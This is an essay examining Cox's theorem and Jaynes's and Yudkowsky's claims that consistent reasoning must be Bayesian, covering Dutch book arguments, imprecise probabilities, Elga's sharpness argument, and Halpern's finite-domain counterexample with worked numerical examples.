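Jaynes considers four plausibilities that might determine the plausibility of "A and B": those of A, of B, of A given B, and of B given A, all on the same background information. There are eleven ways to choose two or more of them. He rejects using only the plausibilities of A and of B, with an example about eye colours similar to the earlier one about coin tosses. For the other choices, he cites Myron Tribus, who worked through this "somewhat tedious analysis" in 1969. According to Jaynes, Tribus found that all but two of the eleven can violate common sense in some extreme case. One of the remaining two, the pair Jaynes wants, combines the plausibility of B with that of A given B. The other combines the plausibility of A with that of B given A.

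If A and B are two wordings of one claim, each is certain given the other, however plausible the claim is. The plausibilities of A given B and B given A therefore can't determine the plausibility of A and B together. The plausibilities of A and of A given B aren't enough either, because both are certain whenever A is, however plausible B is. The same goes for B and B given A. That leaves seven choices, the two pairs that Jaynes accepts and five others. Each of the five adds one or two plausibilities to a pair he accepts, and no example can rule these out, because a rule may ignore the extra inputs. Van Horn met the same difficulty.

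In 2009, readers on LessWrong argued about whether Jaynes had been rigorous enough. A user called smoofra thought this was the worst part of the book. Smoofra objected that Jaynes considers only a tiny and arbitrary selection of the things that the plausibility of "A and B" might depend on, and leaves out the structure of the propositions themselves. Smoofra did not dispute the conclusion, but accused Jaynes of passing off an incomplete argument as complete and of discouraging readers from asking why plausibilities should be real numbers at all.

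Another user replied that Jaynes had not hidden the choice of real numbers. It is one of his basic desiderata, with its own equation number, and he discusses it for more than a page before he sends the reader to the appendix. As for the eleven cases, graduate textbooks leave work to the reader all the time. *Categories for the Working Mathematician*, a widely admired text by Saunders Mac Lane, leaves a proof as an exercise on page 9. Jaynes was more thorough than most, and his book already ran to 727 pages. (This user admitted to not having worked through the cases either.)

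That is a fair defence of leaving the eleven cases to Tribus. But smoofra complained that the list left out possibilities, and a fuller treatment of the list would not have added them. Someone who replied conceded the point and suggested a repair. Since the truth of "A and B" depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true, perhaps Jaynes could have used his axiom that propositions with the same truth value are equally plausible to show that nothing else about A and B matters.

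The axiom that equivalent claims must be treated alike is too weak to guarantee that the plausibility of "A and B" is a function of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Suppose a woman gives 0.5 to rain, 0.5 to wind given rain, and 0.3 to both. She also gives 0.5 to heads on each of two coin tosses, whatever the result of the other, but 0.25 to two heads. She can still treat equivalent claims alike, because "rain and wind" is not equivalent to "two heads". But no function can give both 0.3 and 0.25 for the same inputs, 0.5 and 0.5.

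A defender of Jaynes might ask her why weather should be special. Whatever she knows about how rain and wind go together should already be reflected in the 0.5 she gives to wind given rain. This seems a better argument than the elimination of cases, but it assumes that the same rule should hold for every subject, which some philosophers deny. *Not Bayes*, a chapter on inductive inference, argues against treating the axioms of probability as universal rules of inductive inference.

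### What "consistent" means

For Jaynes, rules are consistent if different routes to a conclusion give the same answer. Suppose someone thinks that multiplying plausibilities gives results that are too low, so she makes the plausibility of "A and B" the average of two numbers. One is the product of the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, and the other is the smaller of those two plausibilities. Suppose also that C has a plausibility of 0.2, B has 0.5 given C, and A has 0.5 given both. To find the plausibility of "A and B and C", she can join B to C first, which gives 0.15, and then add A, which gives 0.1125. But if she joins A to B first, she gets 0.375, and adding C gives 0.1375. Her rule is continuous and strictly increasing, and it seems fine as long as she joins only two propositions. Jaynes wrote that he used Cox's theorems to work out where to look for inconsistencies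 like this, and never had difficulty finding them in other people's ad hoc rules.

But the test applies only to someone who uses a rule to calculate the plausibility of a conjunction from its parts. The woman who gives 0.3 to "rain and wind" assigns that number directly. If she does the same for "rain, wind and thunder", she never calculates it in two ways that could disagree, so she can't be inconsistent in Jaynes's sense. The test also allows the rule of taking the smaller plausibility, which Jaynes has to exclude by appealing to common sense.

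Jaynes could reply that a robot without rules would need an enormous memory. Four propositions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" into 65,536 logically different ones, and his rules give the plausibility of each from sixteen numbers. This is a good reason for a robot to have some rules, but a weaker reason for it to use a single formula with two inputs for every subject.

Jaynes thought it was an open question whether his rules are free of contradiction, but Van Horn points out in a commentary that any textbook on set-theoretic probability shows that they are.

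### "The only consistent rules"

In his more careful statement of the claim, Jaynes wrote that any other rules that use real numbers and differ in content from his lead either to inconsistencies or to violations of his other desiderata. If he meant that every other way of reasoning under uncertainty is inconsistent, he was wrong. His argument does not show that either Shafer's pairs of numbers or a ranking with gaps gives two answers to the same question.

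This version is close to correct, but it needs assumptions that his desiderata don't contain. One is that a single function of two plausibilities gives the plausibility of every conjunction. Another is the density assumption, which he makes in passing while deriving the sum rule. He remarks there that a suitable choice of proposition can give any value from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with his policy of starting every problem from a finite set of propositions.

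Later summaries can omit such assumptions too. *Cox theorem*, a page on a website about Bayesian programming, lists four postulates: plausibilities are real numbers, different calculations of the same plausibility agree, and denials and conjunctions each meet one condition. It concludes that probability is the only means of plausible reasoning for anyone who accepts these postulates. The condition on conjunctions requires only that "A and B" become more plausible when A becomes more plausible and the plausibility of B given A stays the same. Someone who measured every proposition on a different scale could satisfy all four postulates, even though no single rescaling would turn her numbers into probabilities.

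With the missing assumptions added, Jaynes's result still seriously constrains the design of a reasoning machine. If the machine gives each proposition a single number, and calculates the numbers for conjunctions and denials by fixed rules of the kind he describes, then either its numbers are probabilities, possibly rescaled, or it can calculate two different answers to some question.

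## Yudkowsky's "Beautiful Probability" and the link to sure-loss bets

According to Jaynes, someone who breaks the rules of probability risks getting two answers to the same question. In *Beautiful Probability*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky added that such a person also risks losing money. The essay opens with one of Jaynes's examples, in which two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals. One decides beforehand to stop after 100 patients, while the other plans to continue until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop after 100 patients, with 70 cures each.

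Many standard statistical tests depend on what else could have happened in the experiment, so they may count one result as statistically significant and not the other. Yudkowsky thinks the two results are equally good evidence. If the true cure rate is r, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability r^70 × (1 − r)^30, whatever the researcher planned. Both sets of data are therefore about 8.7 times as likely if the treatment cures 70% of patients as if it cures 60%.

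Yudkowsky expects probability theory to be as consistent as arithmetic, where 10 + 10 equals 20 however one splits up the sum. He is interested in Cox's theorem because he wants the mathematics to be unique as well as consistent.

### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky thinks of probability theory as a law, like the second law of thermodynamics, while his opponents think of statistical methods as tools. In their view, regression suits one problem and a significance test another, and a statistician with more tools can handle more problems. The second law implies that no heat engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an imaginary engine, working between the same two temperatures. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the limit applies to every car engine.

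In the same way, the exact Bayesian calculation is often too long to carry out, so people have to approximate it. Yudkowsky claims that an approximation works only to the extent that it resembles the exact calculation. He supports this with Cox's theorem, arguing that whatever obeys Cox's conditions must map onto probability, so "anything that is not Bayesian must fail one of the coherency tests". He says that failing a test opens you to punishments like Dutch books, by which he means accepting bets that together lose for sure or rejecting bets that together gain for sure.

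The step from the theorem to the failed test is valid if one states the theorem with all its conditions, including density. Every system that meets those conditions is probability on some scale, so a system that is not probability on any scale must break at least one of them. But the step works only if "not Bayesian" means "not probability on any scale". Someone who does not update by conditioning is not fully Bayesian either, and she can pass all of Cox's tests.

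Cox's conditions do not mention bets, so it is a separate claim that anyone who fails one of them is open to a Dutch book. That claim is false as stated. A person who has ordinary probabilities for one roll of two dice, and no other beliefs, violates the density assumption, but nobody can make a Dutch book against her if she bets at those probabilities. Yudkowsky could reply that she is still a Bayesian and that he meant people who are not, so a stronger counterexample would need to involve a non-Bayesian.

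### Betting at the square of a probability

Suppose an agent's plausibility for every proposition is the square of a probability. It finds the plausibility of "A and B" by multiplying, so F(x, y) = xy. To find the plausibility of "not A", it takes the square root of A's plausibility, subtracts that from 1 and squares the result, so S(x) = (1 − √x)². If the underlying probabilities are dense, their squares are too, and the agent meets all of Cox's conditions. For a fair coin, it gives heads a plausibility of 0.25. Tails gets (1 − 0.5)², which is also 0.25.

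Now suppose the agent bets at these numbers, using tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. It sells a ticket on heads for $0.25 and a ticket on tails for $0.25. It takes in $0.50 but must pay out $1 however the coin lands, so it loses $0.50 for sure. An agent that used the square roots of probabilities would instead buy both tickets for about $0.71 each, collect $1, and lose about $0.41.

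This agent passes all of Cox's tests, so it is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. But it shows that an agent can pass them and still be open to a Dutch book. The agent can avoid this by taking the square root before betting. Cox's theorem gives no reason to do so, because it treats all order-preserving scales alike. The reason comes from the betting argument of Ramsey and de Finetti, which does not depend on Cox's theorem.

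The betting argument supports Yudkowsky in many cases. Suppose an agent sets the plausibility of "A and B" to the smaller of two values, the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Cox's conditions exclude this rule. If both values are 0.5, "A and B" also gets 0.5. If the agent will buy or sell tickets at these prices, a bookmaker can arrange three trades. In one, the agent sells a ticket on A given B, which pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false.

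| The agent's trade | A and B true | Only B true | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on "A and B" for $0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sells a ticket on A given B for $0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Sells half a ticket on B for $0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The same can happen to any agent that buys and sells each ticket at a single price, if its prices are not probabilities.

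### Two prices instead of one

The most people would pay for something is often less than the least they would sell it for. Suppose a woman will buy a ticket on A for up to $0.30 and sell one for $0.60 or more. She will buy a ticket on not-A for up to $0.40 and sell one for $0.70 or more. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. She has two numbers for each proposition, so she violates Cox's condition that plausibility is a single real number.

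No set of bets that she accepts can lose for sure. Suppose A had a probability of 0.5, so that each ticket was worth $0.50 on average. She never pays more than $0.40 for a ticket and never sells one for less than $0.60, so each of her trades has a positive expected value at that probability, and so does any set of them. A set of trades that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value. She is therefore a counterexample to the claim that failing one of Cox's tests exposes an agent to a sure loss.

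The Dutch book theorem assumes that people will trade at any price, so it does not apply to an agent who refuses to trade at some prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, de Finetti held that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a theory of separate buying and selling prices.

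Bradley's *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) shows how much the Dutch book theorem depends on the assumption. It uses a version of the theorem with four conditions on a person's preferences between bets. She prefers bets that are sure to pay at least as much, her preferences are transitive, and if she prefers each bet in one set to its counterpart in another, she prefers the first set as a whole. Bradley accepts these three conditions. The fourth, Complementarity, is that for any bet at any price, she is willing to take one side or the other.

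Bradley's example is an urn of 100 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. There might be no yellow marbles, so a very cautious person might refuse to pay even $0.10 for a ticket on yellow, and likewise for blue. By Complementarity, she must then pay $0.90 each for a ticket against yellow and a ticket against blue. She will also pay $0.60 for a ticket against red, since 70 of the marbles are not red. The three tickets cost $2.40. Whatever colour comes out, exactly two of them win, so she loses $0.40.

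Without Complementarity, she can refuse to bet on yellow without having to bet against it. Bradley thinks this is reasonable because, as in Shafer's example of life around Sirius, she has little evidence either way. He proves that the most a person will pay for each ticket must still satisfy some constraints, though weaker ones than the probability axioms. For example, her limit for "yellow or blue" must be at least the sum of her limits for yellow and for blue.

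One could force her to take a side and see what she does. Bradley replies that one could also force her to trade only at prices of $0 and $1. To avoid a sure loss, she would have to price every ticket as if she were certain, but that would not show that she is certain of anything.

### Refusing a sure gain

Yudkowsky's definition of a Dutch book also covers people who reject sure gains. Suppose someone offers the woman with two prices a ticket on A for $0.40, and then a ticket on not-A for $0.50. Both cost more than she is willing to pay, so she turns them down. Together they would have cost $0.90 and paid $1, so she has missed a sure gain of $0.10. Someone with a single probability for A could not refuse both tickets, because she would refuse the ticket on A only if her probability for A were 0.4 or less, and the ticket on not-A only if it were 0.5 or more.

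If the woman didn't know about the second offer when she refused the first, it seems harsh to call her irrational. She turned down two gambles she could not evaluate, and learned too late that taking both would have guaranteed a gain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) considers someone who knows in advance that both offers are coming, knows that her opinion will not change in between, and cares only about money. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to refuse both, but admits that he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. Teddy Seidenfeld disagreed, remarking that cowards may be rational. He was referring to a definition attributed to General George Marshall, who is said to have called a coward a man who will not bet on either side of a question at odds of 1 to 2.

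If the two offers come at the same moment, she buys both tickets, because buying both is better than buying neither, whatever happens. Bradley makes the same point about his urn, where tickets on red for $0.30, yellow for $0.10 and blue for $0.10 cost $0.50 in total and are sure to pay $1.

When the offers come one after the other, she needs a policy that covers both. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commenter named Evan suggests she choose in advance among four policies: buy the first ticket, buy the second, buy both, or buy neither. Buying both always beats buying neither, so she can rule out buying neither however likely A is. But she might plan to buy only the second ticket, refuse the first, and then feel free to refuse the second too, because $0.50 is still more than she is willing to pay. Evan replies that a rational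 person does not change her mind without new information.

Elga had anticipated a reply like this. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money, considering the second bet in two situations, one where she has already refused the first bet and one where she was never offered it. Her possible gains and losses from then on are the same in both, so he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse in one and not in the other. He says that to someone who doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no better than a rule against breaking mirrors. Some philosophers answer that people who keep to their plans do better overall. That is a fair reason to adopt the policy, but it may not persuade Sally once the first offer has gone. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs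 can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga relies on a principle about such sequences that he has not established.

Another rule avoids the mistake without any commitment to a plan. Suppose the woman thinks the probability of A is between 0.3 and 0.6, rates each option by its lowest expected value in that range, and predicts how she will respond to the second offer. If she buys the ticket on A for $0.40 and stops there, her expected gain could be as low as −$0.10, so she will buy the second ticket too and secure $0.10. If she refuses the first ticket, she will also refuse the second and gain nothing. So she buys both. Elga (2012) accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that this rule escapes his argument.

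However, Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose she can buy a ticket on heads for $0.45, and the coin is fair and has nothing to do with A. She would buy it, for an expected gain of $0.05. But first a friend is going to tell her whether "heads" and A match (both true or both false) or differ. If they match, heads is as likely as A, which could be as low as 0.3. If they differ, heads is as likely as not-A, which could be as low as 0.4. Either way, she will no longer buy the ticket. She would therefore pay up to $0.05 for her friend to keep quiet.

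That is an odd way to behave, and it may be a good reason to prefer a single probability. But this is an argument about how to make choices over time, and it does not depend on Cox's theorem.

### Reading a Dutch book into Cox's theorem

Smoofra, the LessWrong user who complained about Jaynes's rigour in 2009, wrote that Jaynes and Yudkowsky make it sound as if Cox had proved a general Dutch book argument against everyone who is not a Bayesian. Smoofra added that such a theorem might exist, but that Cox's is not it. The examples above support this objection.

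Even a critic of Yudkowsky makes the same leap. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that good reasoning does not have to approximate an ideal Bayesian. It describes "coherence" as always updating by conditioning, and says people usually defend it with Cox's theorem or Dutch books. When a commenter asked whether coherence meant that degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, the critic said yes, though that is a different requirement from always updating by conditioning.

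In the same comment thread, the critic called it incoherent for a statistician to compare several models and then rely on the one that fits best. The critic argued that this practice must violate one of the assumptions of Cox's proof, because of the proof's uniqueness part, and is therefore likely to be vulnerable to some Dutch book.

A small example shows the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose a statistician thinks a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and gives each model a probability of 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the 80% model rises to 0.8. If she conditioned on this result, her probability that the second toss lands heads would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Instead she adopts the 80% model outright and says 0.8. Her beliefs obey the probability axioms before and after the toss, so she need not have broken any of Cox's conditions.

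A bookmaker who knows her habit can still make a Dutch book against her. Before the first toss, she sells him a ticket on the second toss landing heads for $0.68, with a refund if the first lands tails. She also pays him $0.06 for a ticket that returns $0.12 if the first toss lands heads. If it lands tails, she refunds the $0.68 and loses the $0.06 she paid for the small ticket. If it lands heads, she makes $0.06 on the small ticket but then buys back the larger one for $0.80, $0.12 more than she sold it for. So she loses $0.06 either way. The critic was right that a Dutch book was likely, but she loses because she plans not to update by conditioning, which none of Cox's conditions forbids.

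### Can an approximation approach the ideal?

A defender of Yudkowsky might give up the Dutch book arguments and keep the comparison with the Carnot engine. On this view, probability is a standard, and a method is good if it comes close to that standard. Yudkowsky developed the idea in a later essay, *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, with the example of a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, even if nobody inside can find it. A person without a map may do best to keep her left hand on the wall and walk. If the shortest path turns right at some junction, she should still turn left, because leaving her wall once could leave her circling a disconnected block. But knowing that a shorter path exists might lead her to make a map.

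The maze example is a good defence of thinking about ideals that one cannot reach. It also counts against the claim that an approximation works to the extent that it resembles the ideal, because turning right would make the walker's route more like the shortest path but might leave her lost. A maze at least has an obvious measure of success, the length of the walk. We also need a measure to say that one set of beliefs is closer to the ideal than another, and Cox's theorem does not provide one.

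*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* calls coherence "brittle" because an agent either has it or lacks it, and an approximately Bayesian agent still violates the conditions. This is true of the conditions, but sure losses vary in size, so they could measure how far an agent is from coherence. The careless walker, who lost $5 by being 75% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain, would lose only $1 if she lowered the 75% to 71%. But she could also eliminate the loss by becoming 5% confident of rain and 95% confident of no rain. If black clouds were gathering, these coherent beliefs would be much worse than her original ones.

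Yudkowsky's later essay instead uses a forecaster's expected score for accuracy. No other way of updating has a higher expected score than conditioning. This is correct for suitable scores, provided one calculates the expectation from the forecaster's own starting probabilities. *vae's Shortform*, a summary of Yudkowsky's views, points out that this does not make the forecaster's beliefs more accurate in fact.

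Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but a Bayesian starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. After 18 heads in 20 new tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is 68/120, or about 57%. Someone who reports the observed frequency says 90%, which is the true value.

*Beautiful Probability* answers such cases by arguing that another method can beat the exact Bayesian calculation only by using knowledge that the Bayesian left out, and that once she includes it, she will do at least as well. But the person who reported the frequency may have known nothing extra about the coin. The Bayesian just started with a bad prior. One can reply that an ideal reasoner would have started with a better one, which makes the ideal a much better standard, but Cox's theorem does not determine which prior to start with. The Carnot limit, by contrast, depends only on the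 two temperatures and not on anyone's opinion of them.

Yudkowsky also claims that ordinary statistical methods work because of a hidden Bayesian structure. His example is linear regression, which fits a line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. This gives the same line as a Bayesian estimate with normally distributed errors and a prior that treats all slopes alike. The critic objects that such a prior is not a probability distribution, because an infinite range of equally likely slopes cannot add up to 1. A commenter replies that a very wide prior will do, which is right in practice. If a measurement has a typical error of 1, and the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 100, the Bayesian estimate is 0.9999 times the measurement.

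But hardly anyone has such a wide prior, so it would be strange if regression worked *because* it approximates the beliefs of someone who does. The critic prefers to explain its success with the Gauss–Markov theorem, which needs no prior. Roughly, if the errors average zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated, regression estimates vary no more than those of any other method that is linear in the data and right on average.

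In a passage that vae quotes, the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the lasso, a kind of regression that can set some coefficients to exactly zero. Its estimate is the most probable set of coefficients under a certain prior. With many coefficients, that single point is usually a poor summary of the full Bayesian answer, but some of the lasso's useful properties depend on using only that point. A statistician who replaced it with the full answer would be closer to Yudkowsky's ideal but would lose those properties. Gelman still sometimes finds the Bayesian comparison useful. Ordinary regression corresponds to a flat prior, so if it gives an effect too large to believe, a statistician can improve the estimate by adding what she knows about the usual size of such effects.

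## Halpern's counterexample and LessWrong's replies to it

Yudkowsky's claim that anything not Bayesian must fail one of Cox's tests depends on which tests are on the list. If a system passes them all and still can't be rescaled into probability, the list is too short. Halpern's 1999 paper, *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, described such a system for the list that most people were using at the time. This mattered to AI researchers, several of whom had built on Cox's theorem or on their own variants of it. Dubois and Prade had already published a simpler example in 1990, which makes Halpern's easier to follow.

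### True, false or undecided

In Dubois and Prade's example, the plausibility of "A and B" is the smaller of the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. A small system of this kind can describe a horse race. Suppose a woman knows that exactly one of three horses, Ash, Birch and Cedar, will win. She gives a proposition plausibility 1 if her information implies that it is true, 0 if her information implies that it is false, and 1/2 otherwise. "Ash wins" and "Ash or Birch wins" both get 1/2. If she learns that Cedar has lost, "Ash or Birch wins" rises to 1 and "Ash wins" stays at 1/2.

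Both of Cox's axioms hold here. The denial of an open proposition is also open, so S(x) = 1 − x works. For conjunction, F takes the smaller of two plausibilities. "Ash or Birch wins" has plausibility 1/2, and so does "Ash wins" given that Ash or Birch wins. The smaller of these is 1/2, which matches the plausibility of "Ash wins". The other cases work too, and would even in a race with a million horses. But, as before, no rescaling turns the smaller-of-two rule into multiplication. Requiring F to be strictly increasing excludes this rule, since F(1, 1/2) and F(1/2, 1/2) are both 1/2.

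Halpern writes that Cox's assumptions rule out Dubois and Prade's example, because Cox required F to be twice differentiable and the smaller-of-two rule is not differentiable where its inputs are equal. Smoothness does exclude that rule, but it would not by itself exclude the example of the woman at the races. Her beliefs fix F at only a few points, and a smooth function can pass through all of them if it is allowed to be flat in places.

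Aczél had another condition that excludes her. If A and B can't both be true, he required a strictly increasing function G that gives the plausibility of "A or B" from those of A and B. Ash and Birch each have plausibility 1/2, and so does "Ash or Birch". But "Ash" and "Birch or Cedar" also have plausibility 1/2 each, and one of them must be true, so "Ash or Birch or Cedar" has plausibility 1. No function can give both 1/2 and 1 for the same inputs. Dubois and Prade noticed that their own example has no such G either.

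Someone who wants more than three grades of belief loses little by rejecting this system. Halpern's system is harder to dismiss because its F is strictly increasing and its G is ordinary addition.

### A lottery with twelve entrants

Halpern's domain has twelve possibilities, in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight, which is like the number of tickets an entrant holds in a lottery with one winning ticket.

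| Entrants | Tickets held | What beliefs about them require |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (each × 10^4) | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (each × 10^8) | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (each × 10^18) | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

The reasoner in this example nearly always counts tickets. Suppose she knows that the winner is in the first group. Entrants 1 and 2 hold 5 of its 11 tickets, so she assigns 5/11 to "1 or 2 wins". She assigns 3/11 to "1 wins", or 3/5 if she also knows that 1 or 2 wins. F must therefore turn 3/5 and 5/11 into 3/11, which is their product. The second and third rows work the same way.

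She departs from the ticket count only when, as far as she knows, entrants 10, 11 and 12 could all still win. She then treats entrant 10 as holding δ fewer tickets and entrant 11 as holding δ more, where δ is small and measured in units of 10^18 tickets. So if she knows that the winner is in the last group, she gives "10 wins" (3 − δ)/19 instead of 3/19. She still gives "10 or 11 wins" 5/19, because the shift doesn't change their total. Once she knows that 12 has lost, she uses the actual count again and gives "10 wins" 3/5.

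F can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two groupings. Combining the first two gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19. Combining the last two gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19. The results differ, so F is not associative. Her beliefs fix all four values in the table, so no other choice of F would be associative either.

The reasoner never encounters this disagreement. To encounter it, she would need a single chain of nested propositions with successive plausibilities of 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, which would let her calculate the last proposition's plausibility in two ways. The lottery has no such chain, although each neighbouring pair of values occurs in a different group of entrants.

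Requiring F to be smooth doesn't rule out the counterexample, because her beliefs again fix F at only finitely many points. Halpern proves that F's values at these points increase in the right order, then fits a surface through them that is infinitely differentiable, symmetric in its inputs, and strictly increasing above zero.

A rescaling g that turned the plausibilities in Halpern's counterexample into probabilities would have to obey the product rule. The first and third rows of the table would then make g(3/19) equal to g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19), and the second and fourth rows would make g((3 − δ)/19) equal to the same product. So g would assign the same probability to two different plausibilities and fail to preserve their order. Of the five conditions on Van Horn's list, the counterexample violates only the density assumption.

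Given any one state of information, her numbers are ordinary probabilities that add up to 1, so she satisfies anyone who requires only that beliefs obey the probability axioms at each moment. She differs from a Bayesian because her probabilities in different states of information aren't always related by conditioning. Suppose she knows that the winner is in the last group, and then hears that entrant 12 has lost. Conditioning would take her probability for entrant 10 from (3 − δ)/19 to (3 − δ)/5, but she goes to 3/5.

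Her error is also very small. Halpern makes δ small enough that it never reverses the order an honest count would give two propositions. With these weights, that means moving less than a third of one ticket out of 3 × 10^18. If she bet at her own prices, a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her, but the stakes would have to exceed 700 quadrillion dollars before she lost a cent. Halpern conjectured that any system meeting such conditions is "close" to probability on some scale, but added that it isn't clear how to define closeness.

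The problem arises even without numbers. In 1973 Terrence Fine published a theorem about people who only rank propositions as more or less believable given various pieces of information. He claimed that numbers with an associative F can always represent a ranking with certain properties. The lottery refutes this too, because the argument relies only on which plausibilities are equal and which are unequal, and these are the same for any numbers that preserve the reasoner's ranking.

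### Whose theorem is it a counterexample to?

Halpern accused Reichenbach, Aczél, Tribus and Jaynes of the same mistake. Each had derived an equation for the plausibilities that propositions actually have and then applied it to all numbers. Paris had been the first to see a problem, and wrote that when one fills in the details, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". Versions of the theorem by the AI researchers David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Curtis Langlotz, and by Romas Aleliunas, were false as stated.

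Snow corrected the accusation against Cox. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied to an earlier version of Halpern's paper. In March 1999 he told a mailing list that Cox had assumed associativity for all numbers on page 6 of the 1946 article, just after the associativity equation. He wrote to the list because other scholars had criticised a colleague for relying on a theorem whose correctness seemed to be in dispute.

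Halpern did not answer until May. In a message headed *Re: Cox's Theorem*, Halpern (1999) wrote that he was embarrassed to admit that Snow was right about 1946, but that this had no effect on his results or how to interpret them. Three days later, in *counterexample to cox*, Snow (1999) thanked Halpern for acknowledging that he had no counterexample to a theorem of Cox.

Both men had a point. The lottery is a counterexample to the theorem as people usually cite it, with just the two axioms and perhaps a remark that the functions are well behaved. It shows that in a finite domain the two axioms do not force a reasoner to use probability, even if F and S are as smooth as one likes and the plausibilities of exclusive propositions add. But no associative F fits the lottery, so it is not a counterexample to what Cox proved in 1946. It also does not refute the versions that assume density or settle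 anything about infinite domains, although Halpern thought it suggested that infinite domains need extra assumptions too.

Snow writes in his abstract that Cox's conclusion follows "from premises plainly acceptable to" Cox, and that anyone who denies a premise may deny the conclusion. This defence clears Cox of a mistake, but showing that every coherent reasoner is Bayesian requires premises acceptable to every coherent reasoner.

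Paul Snow, the most persistent defender of Cox's proof in this dispute, rejected the claim that it shows ideal agents must be Bayesian. In one message, he complained that Cox's followers had turned Cox into a legislator who makes it compulsory to represent belief by a single probability distribution, and he compared learning about Cox from some of them to studying Aristotle by reading Ayn Rand. In another, he called the theorem an excellent justification of subjective probability but said it doesn't make orthodox Bayesian methods the only reasonable ones. He gave possibility, the approach that Dubois and Prade work on, as an example of a reasonable alternative.

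In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern set out assumptions that could be added to make the theorem hold. One option, which Cox himself took, is to require the equations for F and S to hold for all numbers, but Halpern sees no reason to do so except that they hold for the numbers in use. The only discussion he could find of the equation for negation was by Paris, and even Snow doesn't mention it.

Nir Friedman conjectured that the theorem holds if no two propositions have the same plausibility, apart from those that are certain or impossible. Even if he is right, this condition would forbid a reasoner from judging the six faces of a die equally likely. Most defenders of the density assumption prefer to enlarge the domain instead.

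### Adding coin tosses

Suppose the reasoner can also consider tosses of a fair coin unrelated to the lottery. Halpern calls this move fairly standard, and Leonard Savage made a similar one in 1954 to justify one of his axioms about preference. With an unlimited supply of tosses, there are propositions with plausibilities arbitrarily close to any number between 0 and 1. If the enlarged system still satisfies Cox's axioms and the other conditions, then all her plausibilities, including those about the lottery, can be rescaled into probabilities.

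Five coin tosses, which have 32 equally likely outcomes, are enough to rule out Halpern's reasoner. If she learns that the actual outcome is on a list of nineteen of them, the first eleven on the list together have plausibility 11/19. The first five have plausibility 5/11 given the first eleven, and the first three have plausibility 3/5 given the first five. The lottery lacked this chain. She can now calculate the plausibility of the first three outcomes in two ways, and the values of F that she needs for the lottery give 3/19 one way and (3 − δ)/19 the other.

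But the coins have this effect only because the same F has to cover both subjects. She could keep her odd beliefs about the lottery and give the coin outcomes their usual probabilities without contradicting herself, though no single function would then describe all her beliefs. As with Jaynes's test of consistency, that is a problem for a machine that works out every conjunction with one routine, but not for someone who assigns her plausibilities directly.

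The coin tosses don't rule out the woman at the races either. She rates heads, two heads in a row, and twenty heads in a row all as undecided, and the smaller-of-two rule works for any number of tosses. To exclude her, we must assume that each extra toss makes an unbroken run of heads less believable, which is strict increase again. With an unlimited number of tosses, that assumption brings back Halpern's complaint about scales with finitely many grades. He also objects to having to extend a system of belief to events that nobody was interested in.

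So introducing the coins is harmless, but the conditions on how to reason about them need justification. Some of those conditions are easy to accept. Most people would fault a reasoner who found twenty heads in a row at least as believable as one, and anyone who accepts strict increase for ordinary subjects has little reason to reject it for coins. Requiring the same F for every subject is more contentious. Van Horn accepts this requirement and complains that Halpern's argument assumes a different plausibility function for every problem.

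### The replies on LessWrong

A LessWrong user asked what Halpern's paper meant for Cox's theorem and for the idea that probability extends logic. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered that the important words were "finite domains". He expected the theorem to fail only in domains with few "bits of randomness", meaning very small problems or problems where nearly everything follows from a few random variables. (Halpern's lottery has about 1.1 bits, little more than one coin toss, because three entrants hold almost all the tickets.) He argued that as the number of bits grows, a rule that exploits the gap in the theorem has to make large jumps closer and closer together, which a reasonable smoothness assumption forbids.

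He compared it to measuring a curve at evenly spaced points. In principle the curve could take any values between them, but if one knows how fast it can change, the measurements nearly determine it.

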